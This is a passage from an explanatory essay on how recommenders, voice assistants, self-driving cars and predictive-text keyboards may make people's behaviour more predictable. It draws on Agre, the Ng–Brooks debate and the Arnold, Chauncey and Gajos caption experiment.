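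People's behaviour changes mainly when the library imposes the grammar, and this makes some events easier to predict. After a checkout, the next entry for that book must be a return or a report that it is missing. But the rules don't help predict which book a reader will choose. If someone picks books at random, the library can easily track the loans, but the next choice is nearly impossible to predict. Agre's argument is therefore about making people's actions easy for a computer to track, whereas Russell's is about making their choices easier to predict.

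Agre says that the more structure a system imposes, the more it can do, but that the structure also creates extra work for people, who have to fill in forms, swipe cards or describe what they do in a fixed vocabulary. They may refuse or do it carelessly, and the effort may make them worse at their jobs.

A designer who wants to avoid these problems can use rough signs of what people are doing. Agre describes a public display that uses a camera to detect when passers-by glance at it and treats a glance as interest in the current topic. When people realised that their head movements affected the display, they wanted clearer cues so that they could control it. A recommender similarly treats a click as a sign of interest. Its users may also start to use such signs as commands, for example by liking a video only to get more of the same kind. Their attempts to steer the system then make their clicks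 more orderly, even if the system has no way to influence their behaviour.

### Speech and search

A commenter on Groff's forum post described seeing this kind of mutual adjustment in his work on product search and recommendation, and on voice-controlled systems. He said that customers measurably changed their behaviour, and got better results, as they and the system adapted to each other. Designers put a fair amount of work into making this go well, including choosing products or subjects that suited the system.

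A person might ask a smart speaker to "play jazz" after it fails to understand a longer request. Her words become easier to recognise, and she gets her music more often. The designers may have deliberately taught her the short form through prompts, or she may have found it by trial and error, possibly without the designers intending it. The recordings would look the same in both cases.

The comment is useful testimony that practitioners see and plan for such changes. But it includes no figures or company names, and it does not separate changes in customers from the effect of choosing easier subjects. For example, a voice service that stops handling difficult requests will become more accurate even if everyone speaks as before.

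### Asking pedestrians to behave predictably

In 2018 the same idea caused an argument about self-driving cars. That March, an Uber test car in Arizona had killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), a preliminary report found that the car's sensors detected her but its software treated the signal as a probable false alarm.

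The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.ai, whether self-driving cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. He thought many could if the person was on a crossing. But he said companies should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", rather than build software to solve the pogo-stick problem.

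Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, quoted the interview in his blog post *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He objected that the industry had promised cars that would fit into existing roads and eliminate traffic deaths, but it now seemed they would do so only if everyone else learned to behave differently. If people's behaviour were that easy to change, he wrote, we could change it today and prevent the roughly 35,000 deaths a year on American roads without self-driving cars. He also pointed out that pedestrians would bear the risk of these cars even though they are not the customers.

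Ng replied in the Los Angeles Times that people have always adjusted to new forms of transport, learning not to stand in front of trains and to drive carefully near school buses because children may run out. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told the newspaper that Ng was "redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". Marcus said that if safety required keeping the cars entirely away from people, trains already ran that way.

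The history of road rules gives both sides some support. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, told the newspaper that jaywalking became an offence in most of the United States only after car makers lobbied for it in the early 1920s. They did so largely to avoid strict speed limits and other rules that might reduce sales. People's behaviour on roads can change to suit a machine, as Ng said, but the change may reflect the interests of whoever sells the machine.

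Ng's public proposal was deliberately aimed at making people easier for software to anticipate, but it was only a proposal. Uber and Waymo, another self-driving company, both said they aimed to handle the world without relying on people to change.

Some people had become less predictable because they adapted to the machine by testing it. Waymo's cars regularly encountered pedestrians who stepped in front of them, moved away and stepped back again, apparently because they expected the cars to be cautious. A model trained on how pedestrians behave near human drivers would have predicted their behavior poorly.

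Drive.ai was also trying to make its cars easier for pedestrians to predict. It painted them bright orange and fitted screens with messages such as "Waiting for you to cross". Brooks had argued earlier, in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, that pedestrians and drivers in towns constantly interact socially. A pedestrian who can't tell whether a car has noticed her may hesitate or run, and a clear signal could make her movements steadier without anyone telling her how to behave.

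### Predictive text

The clearest measured case of people becoming more predictable comes from a study of phone keyboards. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write short captions for 12 photographs, mostly of outdoor activities or familiar scenes. Each person wrote four captions with no suggestions, four with three suggested words always on the screen, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the software's confidence score was fairly high. The order of the three keyboards varied between people.

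The researchers counted a word as predictable if the software's three guesses included it before the writer had typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written with the suggestions hidden, so the measure depends only on the text and not on how the person typed it. They corrected typing errors first, since a misspelt word would have counted as unpredictable.

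| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Other words per caption | Total | Average predictable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 | 55% |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 | 61% |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 | 57% |

With suggestions always visible, captions had an average of 1.14 fewer unpredictable words (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). They also had 0.38 more predictable words, but the number may not have increased at all (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.77). On these averages, about four-fifths of the rise in the predictable share came from people using fewer unpredictable words.

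Arnold and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Someone about to write "a green tennis court" types "a", sees the keyboard offer "tennis", and taps it, leaving out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% contained at least one place where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next one. People also seemed to use about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption when suggestions were always visible. The researchers thought of both analyses after seeing the data, so these results are tentative.

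Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people wrote their longest captions on the keyboard with no suggestions, where they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to type less, those captions would have been the shortest.

This experiment is unusually good at separating steering from learning because the prediction software stayed the same throughout. The software's three guesses included the next word 55% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 61% of the time when they could see them, so the difference came entirely from what people wrote.

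The researchers measured predictability with the same software that made the suggestions, and another model might have found a smaller difference. They had trained the software specifically on captions, and they do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same size. The experiment shows that people wrote differently while suggestions were present, but it did not test whether they wrote differently afterwards. Because everyone used all three keyboards, a lasting habit would probably have carried over into the captions written without suggestions and made the measured effect smaller.

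### Was the software rewarded for changing writers?

The software learned to predict the next word from captions other people had written for a public photo collection. It never received data on how the participants responded to its suggestions, and it did not update during the experiment, so training could not have rewarded it for making anyone more predictable.

This closely resembles the earlier test that scores a system as if people had not changed, yet people's writing still became more predictable. Of the four explanations set out earlier, a side effect fits best. The designers chose to show the most likely words to save typing, which also made those words easier to enter than any others.

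A commercial keyboard could be different. If a company judges its keyboard by how many suggestions people accept, the score rises when writers choose more predictable words, which creates an incentive to change how people write. Ordinary training on old text would not reveal this incentive, but long product tests on the same people could.

Arnold and colleagues also warn that text written with suggestions will be used to train later systems, so even a small bias could reinforce itself. How much it would grow depends on when the keyboard shows suggestions. A keyboard that always shows the three most likely words will mostly keep showing the same ones after retraining, so the first round may account for most of the effect. But if suggestions appear only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, retraining on more predictable text raises that confidence, so suggestions appear in more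 places and influence more of the next round's text.

### From single words to whole drafts

Assistants built on large language models can propose a sentence or rewrite a page, so they can change more of what people write. In earlier research that the 2020 paper describes, phrase suggestions influenced content much more than single-word suggestions did. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) found that suggestions with a positive or negative slant affected how positive people's reviews were. Neither study included people writing without suggestions, so both compare one kind of suggestion with another and do not measure the total effect.

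As with political feeds, a shift in opinion doesn't necessarily make anyone more predictable. Similarity between writers is more likely to do so, because a model trained on a thousand people who accept the same phrasing will predict each one more accurately. But a novelist who uses an assistant to imitate a new style in every chapter could become less predictable.

A test equivalent to the random slate would have everyone write unaided on the same subjects after months with or without an assistant. A model unrelated to the assistant could score how predictable the texts are, so that a preference for the assistant's own phrases isn't counted as general predictability.

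*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes designs that keep writers involved. One has writers type out the assistant's revision themselves, with help from predictive text. Another highlights places in the document that they might want to edit. Arnold and Kim argue that such designs can encourage people to think about their choices.

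Their work is a case study in design, so it doesn't show whether people's writing would stay more varied. In the 2020 experiment, people also approved every word and still left out words they would otherwise have used, which is some reason to doubt the first design. Highlighting may do better, since it draws attention to a passage without making one wording easier to enter than another.

### Effect, cause and consent

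We cannot infer the cause of these effects from their size. Practice with Graffiti raised recognition by 11 percentage points, and suggestions raised the keyboard's accuracy in predicting the next word by 6. Those two figures don't show that Graffiti's designers wanted people to change, or that the keyboard was not trained to change them. We know this because the designers described what they built and why. Without such an account of a feed, a large shift in its users' behaviour would not support Russell's explanation over a side effect.

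A change can be proposed openly without the consent of the people it affects. Graffiti users could see the alphabet before learning it, knew why it was there and could still write normally on paper. Ng made his proposal just as openly, but a pedestrian who never bought a self-driving car would have had to adapt to one.

People can see and ignore every suggestion that predictive text makes, and they like having the suggestions. When Arnold and colleagues asked which keyboard had been most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, participants chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one that showed none 20 times. But a person who accepts the suggestion "tennis" never sees the caption she would have written without it, which would have mentioned that the court was green, so she has agreed to use the tool without knowing how it affects what she writes.

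A feed's users know even less, because they don't see the items it left out or how it ranked the rest. Arnold and colleagues want platforms that offer predictive text to be accountable for its effects on writing. Companies could start by repeating the caption experiment on their own keyboards and publishing the results. Companies that run feeds could do much the same with randomly chosen sets of items.
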